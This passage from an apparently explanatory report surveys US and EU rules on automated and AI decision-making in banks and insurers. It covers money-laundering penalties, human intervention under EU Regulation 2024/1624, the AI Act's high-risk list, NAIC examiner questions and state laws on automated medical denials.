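The spring documents are compatible with the penalty. They give banks more choice over procedures, while the penalty was for failing to report suspicious activity. Bank of America had too few investigators, and its software failed to open cases. Both problems resemble FinCEN's examples of material failure, so the proposed rule would probably not have protected the bank.

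But the penalty concerned conduct from 2018 to 2025, under the older rules and guidance. It can't show how regulators will treat a bank that reduced its testing because of the 2026 guidance and then missed cases.

A firm can also be penalised for how it answers a supervisor. In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million because, according to New York's financial regulator, it had withheld information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for this lack of candour, not for the bank's money-laundering controls. If an examiner asks why a threshold has changed, a bank should hand over the unfavourable test results along with the favourable ones.

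### Human intervention in EU money-laundering decisions

The EU's money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, will apply to most firms from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets them use automated decisions, including those made with AI, but requires “meaningful human intervention” in some of them. These are decisions to:

- accept or refuse a customer, or continue the relationship;
- carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer;
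- increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

The requirement covers acceptances as well as refusals, so a bank that opens accounts automatically can't assume it needs people only for rejections. The article doesn't specify whether someone must look at each routine acceptance. A bank should ask its supervisor before July 2027, because the answer could determine how many staff it needs.

The list doesn't include closing an alert, so a bank could continue to close low-scoring alerts automatically under this provision, unless doing so also reduced its checks on the customer. The article also limits the data that such systems may use to what the bank collects through its customer checks. Customers can ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

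### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes some of the main lending and insurance uses but not others, as follows.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act's list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or calculating her credit score | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | No |
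| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for car or home insurance | No |
| Deciding a private insurance claim | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |

The fraud exception depends on what the software is for. If a lender used a fraud score to judge whether an honest applicant could repay, it would be assessing her creditworthiness and could no longer rely on the exception. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple income limit isn't high-risk even in consumer lending.

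The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system must assign competent people to that job, monitor the results and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. A lender that builds its own scoring system has both sets of duties, although it can meet some of them through the controls that financial law already requires.

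These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the rights to an explanation and human review under data protection and consumer credit law.

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act neither bans nor lists as high-risk, such as software for car claims. EIOPA expects insurers to consider fairness, data quality, records, explanations, human oversight and accuracy, and to do more where customers could suffer more harm. The opinion is addressed to supervisors and creates no new legal duties, but an insurer that pays claims automatically should expect questions on these subjects.

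### The NAIC bulletin and the examiners' questions

In the United States, states supervise insurers, and the NAIC drafts common standards that each state can adopt. Its 2023 model bulletin confirms that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made with AI. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the bulletin also sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and vendor oversight, and about 24 states have adopted it. Insurers in other states must still obey the underlying laws on claims and discrimination.

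The NAIC then wrote a set of questions to help examiners check whether insurers meet the bulletin's expectations. Twelve states began testing the questions in March 2026 (NAIC, 2026). These states have used them in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in general inquiries. The NAIC first called the document the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

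Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the supplement's four optional parts, which cover where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, its high-risk models, and the data in those models. Examiners may ask whether validation is independent of development, which changes require a new validation, and how the insurer learns that a vendor has altered a model.

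Under the guidance in Version 7.0, examiners should also consider whether a human reviewer has real authority to change a decision, whether she is qualified to judge the software, and whether measures such as override rates show that the review process works. An override rate is hard to interpret alone, so an insurer would do well to also report the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch.

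The new version lets examiners leave out some or all of the familiar kinds of predictive model, including rule-based systems and the standard statistical models that insurers use to set prices, because insurers already disclose these to regulators when they file their rates. That makes sense for prices but not for claims, since a rule that automatically denies certain claims wouldn't normally appear in a rate filing. Examiners can still include such rules, and they should. The NAIC also dropped a question about whether insurers test for data that stand in for a characteristic such as race. The industry had opposed that question.

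According to NAIC (2026) minutes, an NAIC official in February credited a participant with wording to clarify that the governance questions are “not intended to create new requirements”. In practice, an insurer that can't answer them will probably have to start keeping new records. The NAIC planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its 14–17 November 2026 meeting, so insurers should check whether it was adopted and read the final text.

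Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) summarises a presentation suggesting that insurers judge the risk of a particular use of AI by how important the decision is, how much the software does alone, whether staff can reconstruct what it did, how quickly its behaviour can change, and how much the insurer depends on a vendor. By these measures, the same language model could be low-risk when it pays a $50 claim for spoiled food and high-risk when it recommends ending a patient's nursing care.

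### State rules on discrimination and medical denials

New York and Colorado have gone further on discrimination. Under New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, an insurer should check whether the AI or outside data it uses in underwriting and pricing has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer should determine whether it has a legitimate reason and look for a less discriminatory alternative. This resembles the effects test that the CFPB removed from federal credit rules in 2026. An insurer in New York therefore has to look for unintended effects that a lender can now ignore under ECOA.

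A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from unfairly discriminating through their use of outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, and requires them to test for this. A draft testing rule the state published in 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates between racial groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have led to further tests.

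A fixed test like this is easy to check but can treat similar insurers differently. Suppose two insurers each approve 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. An insurer with 1,000 applicants in each group has to investigate because the gap is statistically significant, while one with only 200 in each group doesn't have to because the gap isn't significant.

Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that Colorado has not yet adopted rules to implement its legislation. This probably refers to the testing rules, because the state has had governance rules for life insurers since 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

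Some states require a person to decide when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary:

- California: since January 2025, only a doctor or another competent licensed health professional may make such a refusal.
- Texas: since September 2025, the organisations that review care for insurers may not use an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part.
- Arizona: since July 2026, a medical director must review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

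These laws still let insurers approve care automatically. Arizona's wording responds most directly to bulk denials, because it requires an individual review. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many US workers.

### Principles and fixed requirements

The documents differ most in what can happen to a firm that ignores them.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Possible consequence of ignoring it |
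|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | None for that alone, but regulators can act on resulting violations or unsafe practices |
| FinCEN's April proposal | Not yet binding when last checked in October | None, but existing money-laundering rules apply |
| NAIC bulletin and New York circular | Guidance on existing state law | Action under the underlying insurance laws |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance for supervisors | Questions or action under existing insurance law |
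| California, Texas and Arizona laws on medical refusals | Binding | Action by state regulators |
| EU rule on human intervention in money-laundering decisions | Binding from July 2027 | Orders or fines from the national supervisor |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms |

In 2025, the NAIC asked whether it should also draft a model law on AI, which would bind insurers in any state that enacted it. Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) summarises the replies. Supporters wanted the same rules in every state, a minimum level of consumer protection and rules that also covered outside vendors. Opponents argued that regulators should identify specific problems first, that existing law was enough and that changes in technology would soon make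 a detailed statute outdated.

Principles are a better way to regulate referral thresholds than fixed numbers, because the right referral band varies from lender to lender. A legal limit of 10% would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But a firm can describe almost any threshold as proportionate to its risks, and that claim is hard for supervisors to challenge when the principle requires only reasonable judgement.

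A fixed requirement, such as the EU's fraud-rate limits for payments, gives examiners something definite to check. But it can encourage firms to meet only its literal wording. For example, a law that required only a doctor's signature on each denial would allow doctors to sign denials in bulk, as they allegedly did at Cigna.

Supervisors could avoid much of this problem by prescribing the test and letting each firm choose its own threshold. They could require every firm to review a random sample of its automatic decisions, set its limit on missed cases before seeing the results, and report both the limit and the results. This would be hardest on small firms, which need almost as large a sample as big ones.
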